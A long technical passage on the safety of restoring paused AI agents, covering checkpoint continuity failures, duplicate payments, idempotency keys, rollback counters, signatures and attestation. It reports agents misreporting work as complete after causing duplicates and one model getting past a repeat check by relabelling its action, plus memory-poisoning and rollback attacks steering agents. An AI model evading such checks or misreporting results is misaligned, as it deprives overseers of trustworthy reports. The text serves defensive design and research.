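Markers also have to stay on the text when it returns from memory. *Zombie Agents* tested three prompt-based defences, and the attack still worked more than 60 percent of the time. One defence marked the current web page but not the retrieved memory, so text that the agent had already saved came back unmarked. Min and Chen mention an agent called Hermes that labels whole summaries as background and tells the model not to treat them as active instructions. This may stop the model from following some invented plans, but the summary may also be the only place where the owner's real instructions survive.

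### Checking actions that rely on memory

*Zombie Agents* also recommends checking any tool call that memory has influenced, but doesn't test this either. Taken literally, this is hard because everything in the context influences every response. It is easier to check certain kinds of action regardless of what prompted them. The company could block the invoice agent from sending documents to any address outside the company's contact list. That would stop the forwarding whether the cause was an outsider, an old habit or the summariser.

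These checks cause delays, and some false alarms when the company has a good reason to email someone new. They also cover only the actions that somebody thought to list. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule that the agent should recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. GPT-5.5 did so in all ten trials, without needing a tool.

### Starting clean

The most thorough option is to discard the restored text and restart the agent. This works well against drift, since the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested hardly drifted without an inherited history. It also removes invented plans, though the harness could introduce new ones when it writes the next summary.

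Opening a new session does not remove instructions planted in an agent's memory. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*From Storage to Steering*, 2026) put a lasting instruction about which tool to use into agents' memories, then gave them ordinary tasks in new sessions with no conversation history. The agents chose the wrong tool in 97 to 100 percent of trials, compared with none when the memory was clean or contained only harmless entries. In a further test, explicit correction didn't fix the behaviour in any trial. A clean start therefore has to cover the memory as well as the conversation, and the workspace files too, given what Haiku did when it found its own earlier code.

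A clean start does more harm when more of the work exists only in the discarded text. One method Min and Chen compared keeps the first message and the most recent steps and drops everything in between. On easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 96 percent of the time with this method and 98 percent with its full history. On hard tasks, its success rate fell from 70 to 19 percent, and it took about three times as many steps. A single clean start would do less harm than dropping old text throughout a task, but given these results, the best time for one is probably between tasks. An agent that starts clean also loses every legitimate rule and preference that its owner has stored nowhere else.

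The company can reduce this loss by rebuilding the invoice agent's context from records that neither outsiders nor the agent can change. On Monday the harness would load the operator's system prompt, the finance manager's rules in her own words, her approvals from the accounting system and the bank's list of completed payments. It would leave out the transcript, the summary and the agent's notes. The agent would have to match the packaging invoice to its purchase order again, and it would no longer know which suppliers tend to send duplicates. If it still forwarded invoices, the company would know to look for the instruction in the restored records or in something the agent had read since Monday morning.

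## Can a correctly restored checkpoint still be unsafe?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to remove malware from a program before its release. The agent deletes the malicious code and runs a security scan, which passes. A later step of the release fails, so the company rolls the files back to a checkpoint from before the deletion. The malware returns, but the agent's conversation still contains the passing scan result, so the agent releases the program as verified.

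Wu and colleagues produced this failure with Hermes, a general-purpose agent, by using malicious instructions to steer it towards the rollback. Nobody forged the scan result or altered the checkpoint, and Hermes restored the files correctly. The danger came from combining genuine saved items that didn't belong together, whereas the lost rules and planted goals described earlier were faults in the saved text.

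### What a safe restore has to preserve

Wu and colleagues treat an agent as a set of components, such as the conversation, the files and the running tools, which change independently of one another. Each change happens through an event

e = (a, ξ)

where a is the operation, such as running a test, and ξ covers everything else that affected the result, such as the model's random draws or an outside service's reply. Since a restore resets only the components inside the recovery boundary, the resumed agent can combine states from different times.

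A safe restore has to preserve what they call *execution continuity*, which means that some valid run without a rollback could have produced the same combination of security-relevant decisions, assumptions and effects. The malware case fails this test because no such run would have combined the malicious files with a passing scan.

Continuity can also break at the agent's first step after it is restored. An invoice agent might be restored to the moment just after the finance manager approved a payment, when it was normal to have her approval and no record of the payment. If the bank has sent the money since then, the agent's next step is to pay again, which an uninterrupted agent would not do under a single approval.

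### Five ways to break continuity

Wu and colleagues describe five failures, none of which requires anyone to corrupt a checkpoint.

*Missing state* means the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and notes that it is valid. After a crash, the framework restores the note but recreates the file from its original template, because the file wasn't in the checkpoint. The agent then installs a configuration that nobody has checked.

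A checkpoint has *inconsistent state* when all its parts are present but date from different moments. For example, an agent might fix a security hole and test the fix, then resume with the conversation from after the tests and the files from before the fix. To prevent this, a checkpoint that reflects an event must also reflect every earlier event that led to it, at least among the components it covers. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files and the task history separately, so they can create this mismatch themselves.

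A *changed outside world* can make a consistent checkpoint out of date. This failure occurs when the assumptions in the saved state were true at the time of saving but are false at the time of restoring. For instance, an agent might save a list of current employees and, after a restore, send confidential documents to somebody who has since left. In a test with Cline, an agent prepared an email-forwarding rule for a test mailbox. By the time it resumed, the mail service had switched to the user's real mailbox, and the agent applied the rule there.

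*Different replay* happens when the agent repeats a step and gets a different result. Suppose a release agent runs a random selection of tests, one of them finds a defect, and the agent crashes before saving the result. After the rollback, it draws a new selection that misses the defect and releases the program. Anyone who can trigger rollbacks repeatedly can force the agent to repeat the step until it gets the result they want.

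The last failure is a *forgotten effect*, where the agent has changed an external system but the restored state has no record of the change. For example, an agent might create an access key for a cloud service and crash before saving the key's identifier. When it resumes, it creates a second key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but nobody is tracking it.

### How common the failures are

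Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Most tasks involved working at a command line, and others used databases or a simulated household. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for the five failures. The table shows the share of each system's runs in which they confirmed a failure, calculated from their counts.

| System | What it mainly restores | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside world | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
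|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | A whole machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

Resumed agents commonly lack some of their earlier state because most checkpoints save only part of it. They also commonly replay steps differently because models and tools often give different results the second time.

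Forgotten effects were rare mainly because most of the tasks involved only local files, databases and simulated environments, and few made lasting changes to an outside service. An agent that pays invoices makes such changes many times a day, so the 2.3 percent figure is a poor guide to how common forgotten effects would be for it.

E2B had no cases of missing or inconsistent state because its snapshots capture the whole machine at a single moment. But a snapshot can't stop the outside world from changing, determine the model's next random draw or unsend an email. Wu and colleagues also point out that a snapshot can miss records the agent's framework keeps elsewhere, so operators who run their harness outside the copied machine may not get the full benefit.

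The systems save checkpoints at different moments, so the table isn't a safety ranking. CrewAI, for example, had no failures from changes in the outside world because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside.

The figures also count hazards, which may not lead to harm. Wu and colleagues labelled a piece of state "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which is a broad test. Whether anyone could exploit a hazard depends on the application and on what an attacker can influence. The researchers picked 30 confirmed cases and built an attack for each, assuming that the attacker could slip malicious instructions into the agent's task. All 30 attacks worked. The results are good evidence that the hazards are real, although an attacker who can already give the agent instructions has other ways to do damage.

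The hazards of rolling back are harder to accept because it often doesn't repair failed work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough to repair only 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

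### Paying one invoice twice

The forgotten effect is the most important failure for the invoice agent. Suppose the harness treats paying the supplier and fetching the receipt as one step, and saves a checkpoint only after both are done.

1. The finance manager approves the payment, and the harness saves a checkpoint that records it as approved but not yet paid.
2. The agent sends the request, and the bank pays the supplier €18,400.
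3. The agent asks for the receipt, but the request fails and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the latest checkpoint, in which the payment is still outstanding.
5. The agent pays again, so the supplier has received €36,800 under one approval.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with LangGraph. An attacker owned the service that supplied the receipts and made it fail on purpose, but an ordinary network fault could have the same effect. The model is correct to pay, given a valid approval and no sign of a payment.

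Framework makers know about the problem but leave the hard part of solving it to developers. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* warns that a step still running when the state was saved starts again from the beginning, so developers have to make its effects safe to repeat. LangChain similarly tells developers who use LangGraph to design workflows that behave the same way every time and can safely run twice.

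Changing when the harness saves doesn't solve the problem. If it saves after the payment, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment, and the agent pays twice. If it saves "paid" before sending the money, a crash in between leaves the payment marked as done, and the supplier gets nothing. The harness can't save and pay in a single step, because the checkpoint and the payment are in different systems and either one can fail alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the gap between saving and paying "the interval that cannot be closed".

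Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save each time. Saving afterwards went wrong in 90 workflows and saving beforehand in 93. Because they placed each failure where it would do damage, these figures don't measure how often real payments go wrong, but they show that changing the order only changes the kind of mistake. A company might still prefer a missed payment to a duplicate one, since an unpaid supplier will complain, while one paid twice may keep quiet.

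### Why the bank may not notice

Banks and payment companies have long handled repeated requests by having the sender attach a reference number to each payment. If the same number arrives twice, the bank pays only once. This works for ordinary programs because they can send an identical request when they retry.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how this protection can fail with AI agents. They ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and gave it a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made up a reference, transferred the money and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It had no trace of the first reference, so it made up another, and the bank accepted the repeat transfer as new. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

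The experiment was small and used one model, but the control runs show that the restore caused the duplicates. Each transfer looked legitimate in the bank's records, so the company might not find the mistake by checking transfers one at a time. Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve widely used agent frameworks and found that users of all twelve had reported problems with the side effects of tool calls, including emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

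### Approvals that come back

A rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a customer asks a company to delete her data, and a manager issues a single-use approval for the deletion. The agent deletes the data. An employee then rolls the agent back to just after the approval, so the agent has the approval again and no record of using it, and directs it to delete a different customer's data.

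Whether a used approval can be reused depends on how the deletion service checks it. If the service checks only that the approval has a valid signature, it will accept the approval again, because the signature hasn't changed. Both attempts to reuse an approval under this check succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected the reuse.

That list is a simple remedy, but it works only if the rollback doesn't revert the list too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot. If the company keeps the finance manager's approvals in its accounting system, that system should also record which ones the agent has used. The company should be careful after restoring the accounting system from a backup, since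 some used approvals may look unused again.

A list of used approvals works best if each entry records what the approval was for. In the deletion example, the approval should have named one customer, so that the service could reject it for any other customer, even on its first use.

### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues also propose a more general safeguard called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times, and sort the request into one of three cases.

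If the agent repeated a request, ACRFence would *replay* the recorded answer without repeating the action. The invoice agent would try to pay, receive Monday's confirmation from the log and carry on. If the request differed materially, such as by naming a new recipient, ACRFence would block it and show the agent what happened before. The agent could then continue only by explicitly starting a *fork* with its own label. If the agent tried to reuse an approval, ACRFence would report that the approval had already been used.

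This would still allow rollbacks for the legitimate purpose of trying something different. Always replaying the old result would make a second attempt pointless, while always running the new request would cause duplicates.

But Zheng and colleagues hadn't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how well it would sort requests. They acknowledge that the small model could misclassify a request or that an attacker could fool it. Suppose the packaging supplier sends a second, genuine invoice for €18,400. If the model treats the new payment as a repeat, the agent receives the old confirmation and the supplier isn't paid. The log could also miss a payment if the crash came after the bank made it but before it was recorded.

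*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that takes the decision away from a language model. Every tool call passes through a trusted program, which keeps a record that the agent cannot change. In the paper's main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, chooses a supplier and authorises the payment. It then goes back to the checkpoint to consider another supplier.

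When the restored agent asks for approval again, the program reuses the first approval, because its record links both requests to the same purchase. The program must also stop the agent from continuing with the second supplier, since the payment to the first is already authorised. Before accepting a restore, the program works out every way the task can still finish within the rules. It discards any that could block a result the school still requires, and refuses the restore if none remain.

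Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that this check always gives the right answer within their model. They also prove that a correct decision requires more than a complete list of past calls and approvals. The record must also show which approval belongs to which purchase, because two otherwise identical lists can require opposite decisions. The main drawback is that somebody has to define the permitted workflow in advance. That seems manageable for paying invoices, but much harder for an agent whose owner asks it for something different every day.

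### Making a repeat harmless

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a payment limit to €10,000 is idempotent, but sending €18,400 is not. A service can make payment requests safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a stricter version of the reference number. The service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat.

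*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how much these keys help. Nine recent models did office jobs such as billing customers and announcing software releases, using simulated services that sometimes failed to reply or acted late. When the services offered a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, agents used one in 98 percent of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first request or changed it when retrying.

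Li's agents still had the whole conversation, so they could see the first key. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the payment can't see it, which is why the simulated bank in Zheng and colleagues' test paid twice. So for a resumed agent, it matters who creates the key and when.

The model is a poor choice for labeling its own actions. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a small pilot in which gpt-oss-20b had to label its actions so that the software around it could catch repeats. This didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new label. In one part of the pilot, the software flagged a repeat three times, and each time the model got past the check by using a new label. The paper also cites a study in which agents changed the action's key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

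The harness could compute the key from the content of the request instead. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

k = hash(agent, type of action, details, approximate time)

where a hash is a short code that a computer calculates from its input. The same input always gives the same code. This suits a retry a few seconds later, but if the harness recalculates the key after a weekend, the time has changed and so has the key. A harness that gives each restored copy a new agent name would have the same problem.

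Leaving out the time causes the opposite error, because two genuine invoices with the same details would share a key. Trofimov and Novikov checked how keys based only on content would have worked in 30 harmful recoveries by agents, mostly in a simulated shopping app. The keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the recoveries. But in 30 episodes across all the confirmed cases they studied, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent sometimes had to add a product to the cart again after emptying it.

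*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each piece of work its own key. The invoice agent could use the approval request's number. The harness can create this number before the manager sees the request and store it with her answer. Every copy of the agent that later acts on her approval sends the same key, whichever checkpoint it started from and however the model words the request.

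Preventing a duplicate payment still depends on the bank. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, note that the guarantee offered by Stripe, a payment company, depends on how long it keeps a key and whether the details of the repeated request match. If the bank discarded Friday's keys before Monday, it would treat the repeated payment as new. An operator who expects long pauses should check how long the bank keeps keys.

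If a service doesn't accept keys, the company can block duplicates itself. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply repeating a request after losing the confirmation caused a duplicate in all 400 runs of workflows with no protection, but caused none in a workflow where the database rejected second copies. The company's accounting system could similarly block a second payment for the same invoice number.

Preventing repeated actions doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that the agent did further harm in about a quarter of such cases. Of the 30 harmful recoveries they confirmed, the agent repeated an action in 20. In the other ten, it deleted something it should have left alone or took a wrong new action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. These agents hadn't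 gone back to a checkpoint, and most of the models are now old, but the results show that an agent can do further harm after a failure even when it remembers what it was doing.

### Finding out what happened

An idempotency key can prevent a second payment, but it doesn't show whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a system that handles both problems. It records each action before sending it, marks the action as under way and, after a crash, checks with the outside service to find out what happened. If the service can't confirm the outcome, the system leaves the action unresolved rather than guessing.

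In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, Xu's full system caused no duplicate actions, while each of three simpler versions caused 117. When the system couldn't ask the service whether an action had gone through, it still caused no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. An invoice agent in that position wouldn't pay a supplier twice, but it couldn't tell the supplier whether the payment had been sent.

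The full system ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version. That hardly matters for invoices, since even the slower of the two test computers managed three actions per second. A more serious problem is that the system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made its own record-keeping fail, and somebody at the company would have to look into each one.

Li proves that asking the service also has a limit. Suppose the agent sends a payment request and gets no reply. The bank's list shows no payment whether the request was lost or is still waiting in a queue. Let T be the longest the agent takes to resend a lost request, and λ the time before a completed payment appears on the list. If the original request takes longer than T + λ to go through, the agent will already have resent it, and the bank will pay twice.

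In Li's tests, the strongest models rarely caused duplicates when a check could reveal what had happened. They did so in 0.5 percent of runs after a lost confirmation, but in 56 percent when the first request was still on its way. Waiting before checking helped only partly when delays varied widely. A wait of up to an hour led to the correct result in 84 percent of runs, compared with 94 percent when the harness automatically attached a key to every action.

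The danger is therefore greatest when a harness restarts a crashed agent within seconds. By Monday, a payment from Friday has probably gone through or failed, so a check then is much more reliable.

However, a weekend leaves more time for other facts to change. Wu and colleagues found no system that rechecks everything the restored state depends on outside the checkpoint. For a payment, the harness could do a useful part of this with a few lookups to check that nobody has already paid the invoice, the supplier hasn't withdrawn it, the bank details are the ones the manager saw, and she hasn't cancelled her approval. The accounting system should repeat these checks when it releases the money, in case something has changed since the harness checked.

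The saved text can make these checks easier or harder. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, most often "now" and "current state". If Friday's notes say "pay by tomorrow", the agent may work out the wrong date on Monday. Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact times, versions and names, so the invoice agent should note the payment's due date and the account number the manager approved.

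The agent's own report can't replace these checks. In the main part of Li's study, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that caused a duplicate, and most of those reports mentioned no uncertainty. The finance manager has to look at the bank statement to find out whether the supplier has received €18,400 or €36,800.

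## How can anyone check that a saved state is genuine and current?

Over the weekend, the invoice agent's checkpoint is stored in a database or on a disk. An administrator could edit it, a thief with a stolen password could replace it, or a faulty backup job could restore Thursday's copy. If the harness accepts a checkpoint as "valid" on Monday, "valid" could mean any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

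| Claim about the saved state | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the bytes | A digital signature |
| It is the latest version | A counter or similar record kept outside the checkpoint |
| It runs on the stated software and model | Remote attestation |
| Its content is harmless | Partial evidence only, such as records of where each entry came from |

### What frameworks assume about storage

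Microsoft tells developers who use its Agent Framework to treat checkpoint storage as trusted, private infrastructure and never to load a checkpoint that somebody may have tampered with. Developers have to secure the storage themselves, with file permissions, encryption and access controls.

A tampered checkpoint could let an attacker run code, as well as give the agent false text. Some checkpoint formats contain program objects, which the software rebuilds as it reads the file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), a security notice about LangGraph, warns that someone who can write to the checkpoint database might exploit this step. According to GCVE's *GHSA g48c 2wqr h844*, which covers the same flaw, they could run their own code inside the application and reach its passwords and keys. The remedy is a list of permitted data types, and Microsoft's file and database storage options apply one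 by default.

A later LangGraph notice on GitLab reports no sign that anyone has exploited a related flaw, and says that a stranger gaining the ability to rewrite the database is already a serious incident. The risk is modest for most companies, but it is a good reason for the harness to check a checkpoint's signature before reading the rest of the file.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

The harness signs a checkpoint by computing the checkpoint's hash and combining it with a private key. On Monday, anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature against it. If somebody had changed €18,400 to €81,400, or deleted the rule about payments over €10,000, the check would fail.

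One signature should cover the whole checkpoint. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that hash each saved object, then hash the collection, and sign the result. If each part had its own signature, the harness could accept Friday's conversation with Thursday's files, the kind of mismatch that Wu and colleagues exploited in their malware example. The private key must also be kept where neither the storage administrator nor the agent can read it. An agent that can run commands on the harness's machine might find a key stored there and use it to sign anything.

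Even a perfect signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is the latest one. The checkpoint that the harness signed on Thursday is still genuine on Monday. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) calls deliberately supplying an old state a rollback attack. Its examples include returning a password checker to its state before a user changed their password. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account that holds 300 and pays out 100 and then 200, leaving nothing. An attacker restarts the software from its first saved state, the balance is 300 again, and the account pays out another 100 that it doesn't have.

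A timestamp isn't enough to establish that a checkpoint is the latest one. If a checkpoint is stamped 4 pm on Friday, the harness can't determine from the timestamp whether it saved another one at 5 pm.

### A counter that only goes up

The usual solution is to number the states and keep the latest number outside the checkpoint, in a counter that nobody can lower. In the procedure that Burke and colleagues describe, the harness would save state n with the seal

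seal = Sign(hash(D ‖ n))

where D is the hash of the whole checkpoint and ‖ joins two pieces of data. When the harness loads a checkpoint, it checks the signature, compares n with the counter and then compares the data with D.

Suppose state 7 of the invoice agent records the packaging payment as approved but unpaid, and the counter is at 7. After the agent pays the supplier, the harness saves state 8, which records the payment, and raises the counter to 8. If somebody supplies state 7 on Monday, its signature is still valid but its number doesn't match the counter, so the harness refuses it.

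If the harness crashes after saving state 8 but before raising the counter, storage holds both states and the counter is still at 7. A harness that requires an exact match would refuse state 8 and accept state 7, and the agent would try to pay again. The harness could instead accept either an exact match or a state one ahead of the counter, and then raise the counter if needed. This lets it resume from state 8, but anyone who controls the storage can still hide state 8 and supply state 7, which matches the counter.

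Raising the counter before saving causes the opposite problem. If the system crashes between the two steps, the counter is at 8 but storage holds only state 7, which the harness will always refuse. Parno and colleagues point out that the program then becomes unusable. Somebody would have to reconstruct the lost state by hand.

Memoir avoids both problems by replacing the number with a summary of every request the program has received:

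hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth request. Before the program handles request 8, ordinary software saves state 7 and the request to disk, and the program stores h₈ in protected memory. If the machine then crashes, the software returns state 7 and request 8 to the program. The program checks that hash(h₇ ‖ r₈) equals the stored h₈, runs the request again and recreates state 8. A different request would fail the check, so nobody can use a crash to try one. Parno and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the design is safe, and found that it added 76 milliseconds to each request.

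Running a request again is safe only if the program does the same thing each time. Zheng and colleagues note that Memoir and ROTE assume this, whereas a language model may respond to request 8 differently the second time. A harness could avoid this problem by treating each model response as an input, as Memoir does with the time of day. It would save the response before acting on it and, after a crash, reuse it instead of calling the model again. The payment would still need an idempotency key, because the crash might have come after the bank sent the money.

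### Where to keep the counter

Hardware counters have been slow and fragile. The security chips that Parno and colleagues considered were required to support only one increase every five seconds, and one write per second would wear out their protected memory in less than 28 hours. Matetic and colleagues tested Intel's SGX, a system for running programs in a protected part of the processor, and found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the counter became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A harness that saved a checkpoint every ten seconds would wear out the counter in about four months. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery deleted all the counters. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV systems have no trusted counter at all, according to Burke and colleagues, so operators have to add a separate chip or a counter service.

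In ROTE, several machines keep counters for one another. When a program saves a state, it sends the new number to the group, and when it restarts, it retrieves that number. An attacker would have to reset every machine in the group to pass off an old state as current. An update takes one or two milliseconds on a local network. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers similar protection as a cloud service, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds when it uses Microsoft's Azure storage. Either delay would be small compared with the seconds an agent's model usually takes to respond.

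A counter doesn't stop two copies from starting at the same time. Matetic and colleagues warn that an attacker can run two copies of a program and send updates to one and questions to the other. Two invoice agents could both start from state 8 while the counter is at 8. To prevent this, the harness could register one copy with the counter service as the owner of state 8, and the service would reject a second claim. Memoir handles software upgrades in a similar way. The old program checks the new one, passes on its state in a form that only the new one can read, then rejects all further requests.

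A strict counter also blocks rollbacks that the company wants. Burke and colleagues built REBOUND, which treats an authorised rollback as a new state. In the invoice example, going back to state 7 would create a state 9 with the contents of state 7 and a record of who ordered the rollback and why. A protected program checks that the person has permission and adds the event to a log that nobody can secretly edit. The list of available versions needs protection too. Otherwise an attacker could show the administrator an outdated list with a valid signature, and the administrator might restore a version the company has since withdrawn.

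Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, where it added less than a second to the build time of simple projects and less than 5 percent to that of complex ones. It hasn't been tested the same way on agents, and an authorised rollback can still restore an agent's stale approvals.

### What remote attestation measures

The wrong program can still load a genuine, current checkpoint. For example, somebody may have altered the harness to skip the counter check. *Remote attestation* lets a person elsewhere check which software is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs inside.

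Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement m.
2. The program takes an input x, produces a response r and computes d = hash(x, r).
3. The hardware platform puts m and d in a document and signs it with a protected key.
4. The person checking verifies that signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and compares d with the hash of the input and response they have.

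For a resumed agent, x could include the checkpoint's hash and a random number the company has just chosen. The hash would tie the document to state 8, and the random number would prevent anyone from reusing Friday's document.

Jin and colleagues used this method to prove that an OpenClaw agent's responses had gone through a particular safety filter. In 210 trials, they altered the filter's code, the signed document or the response, and the check caught every change. Responses took 34 percent longer on average, and each signed document took about a tenth of a second to produce. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. The proof shows only that the filter ran, and one of the filters they tried caught 54 percent of unsafe text. Because that filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it.

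The measurement also left out much of what the owner of a paused agent would want to know. The hardware measured the filter and the program around it, but the developer's agent loaded afterwards, unmeasured, so that its prompts could stay private. The model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so the document could show which service the program was built to call, but not which weights produced the response. An invoice agent that uses a closed model has the same gap unless the model's provider offers its own attestation.

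*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the model inside the protected environment, which can show that the deployed model is the one that passed an audit. This would also catch mistakes such as deploying the wrong version. The prototype was slow because it ran the model without graphics chips, and it needed a compressed version of the model. With suitable chips, the overhead might fall to about a factor of five. *AgenTEE* (2026) puts the agent's software, the model and other companies' apps into separately attested areas on a small device, and reports adding less than 5.15 percent to the running time. The two systems do different jobs on different hardware, so neither figure is a good estimate for a large model in a data centre.

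Attestation doesn't replace the counter. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain that a trusted execution environment can't resist rollback without an additional mechanism for saved state. They compared seven systems and found that none fully guaranteed that messages and attestation documents were fresh. They also warn that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will still pass attestation, because the hardware correctly measures the poisoned weights. Everyone involved must also trust the hardware maker or cloud provider.

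### When genuine content is harmful

The fraudster's false note about the supplier's bank account would pass every check described so far. The agent read the email during its normal work and the harness saved the note, so the signature is valid, the counter matches and the software is the right version.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested signatures against three scripted attacks that plant text of this kind in a memory system where each author signs its own entries. Signatures stopped an attack that planted entries to be triggered by a matching request. They failed against false records of past experience and against outside text that the agent had summarised in its own words. In the last case, the agent signs the summary itself, so the signature is genuine.

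The proposed defence records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and how strongly. If a chain of strong links leads back to outside text, the new entry counts as untrusted. The agent can still read it, but the system blocks sensitive actions that depend on it. This stopped all three attacks and took less than a millisecond per operation. A separate test used a real model set up to be easily misled by tool results. Attacks succeeded in all six banking tasks with signatures alone and in none with the added records. With the model's normal set-up, only one of the six attacks succeeded even without a defence.

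These tests are small, but they support labelling entries by origin, which the memory-poisoning studies had recommended without testing. Measuring influence is the hard part, because it can fade each time the agent rewrites a memory. In Ouyang and Hou's example, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30 percent weaker, so the fifth has a strength of about 0.22 and a threshold of 0.3 would miss it. They recommend 0.1 for chains of that length, but a lower threshold will also block more harmless work. The company would also need a way to clear entries that a person has checked.

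*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for agents on supercomputers that goes beyond the identity of the software and attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This could expose an invoice agent that started emailing documents to strangers, but it might not expose one that paid the fraudster, because paying an approved invoice is the agent's job.

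### A resume check, step by step

Attestation comes first because an altered harness could skip all the other checks. Signature verification comes before any step that requires reading the checkpoint's contents.

| Step | What a pass establishes | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the harness without any saved state or passwords, and check its attestation | The expected software is running on genuine hardware | Which weights a closed model uses, or whether the software had flaws from the start |
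| 2. Check the signature over the whole checkpoint | Someone with the harness's key signed exactly these bytes | Whether a later state exists |
| 3. Compare the state's number with the outside counter | The counter has recorded no later state | What happened in a step that a crash interrupted |
| 4. Register this copy as the state's only owner | No second copy can pass this step | Whether a copy that ignores the check has its own bank login |
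| 5. Trace the origin of saved entries and reload the standing rules | Which entries are known to depend on outside text | Whether those entries are true |
| 6. Look up the approval, the invoice and the bank details in outside records | What those records contain now | Whether they are correct, or will change before the payment |

The agent should receive the bank login only after all six steps succeed. Forough and colleagues note that a verifier can withhold secrets until attestation succeeds, and the company can apply the same rule to the other five steps. Outside services can help with the last step by providing signed records of the actions they have completed, which the checkpointing design by Zheng, Song and colleagues relies on. A bank's signed receipt, for example, could show whether it had already paid an invoice.

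If the signature fails, the harness should reject the file and look for another copy. If the number is lower than the counter, someone has to find the later state or formally authorise a return to the old one. If the number is one higher than the counter, the harness probably crashed while saving, and the bank's records can show whether the payment went through.

A company that runs the harness on its own well-guarded server could reasonably skip attestation, which is most useful when somebody else controls the machine. Signatures and counters add little enough overhead to use for any agent that handles money. But to catch the false bank details, a clerk would probably have to phone the packaging supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

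## Can the audit record survive a restart?

Suppose the finance manager sees on the bank statement on Tuesday that the packaging supplier has received €36,800. The harness crashed and restarted the invoice agent on Monday, and somebody may also have started a second copy. To find out what happened, the company needs an audit record, the stored account of what the agent received, decided and did. The harness that crashed usually writes this record, and a restart can shorten it, split it or leave two versions.

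### What an investigator has to reconstruct

The investigator first needs to know which saved state the harness loaded. "Monday's checkpoint" could mean several files, so the record should include the checkpoint's number and hash, the model's name and the harness version. It should also name whoever authorised the resume, since different people may be responsible for a manager's click, an automatic retry and an administrator's command.

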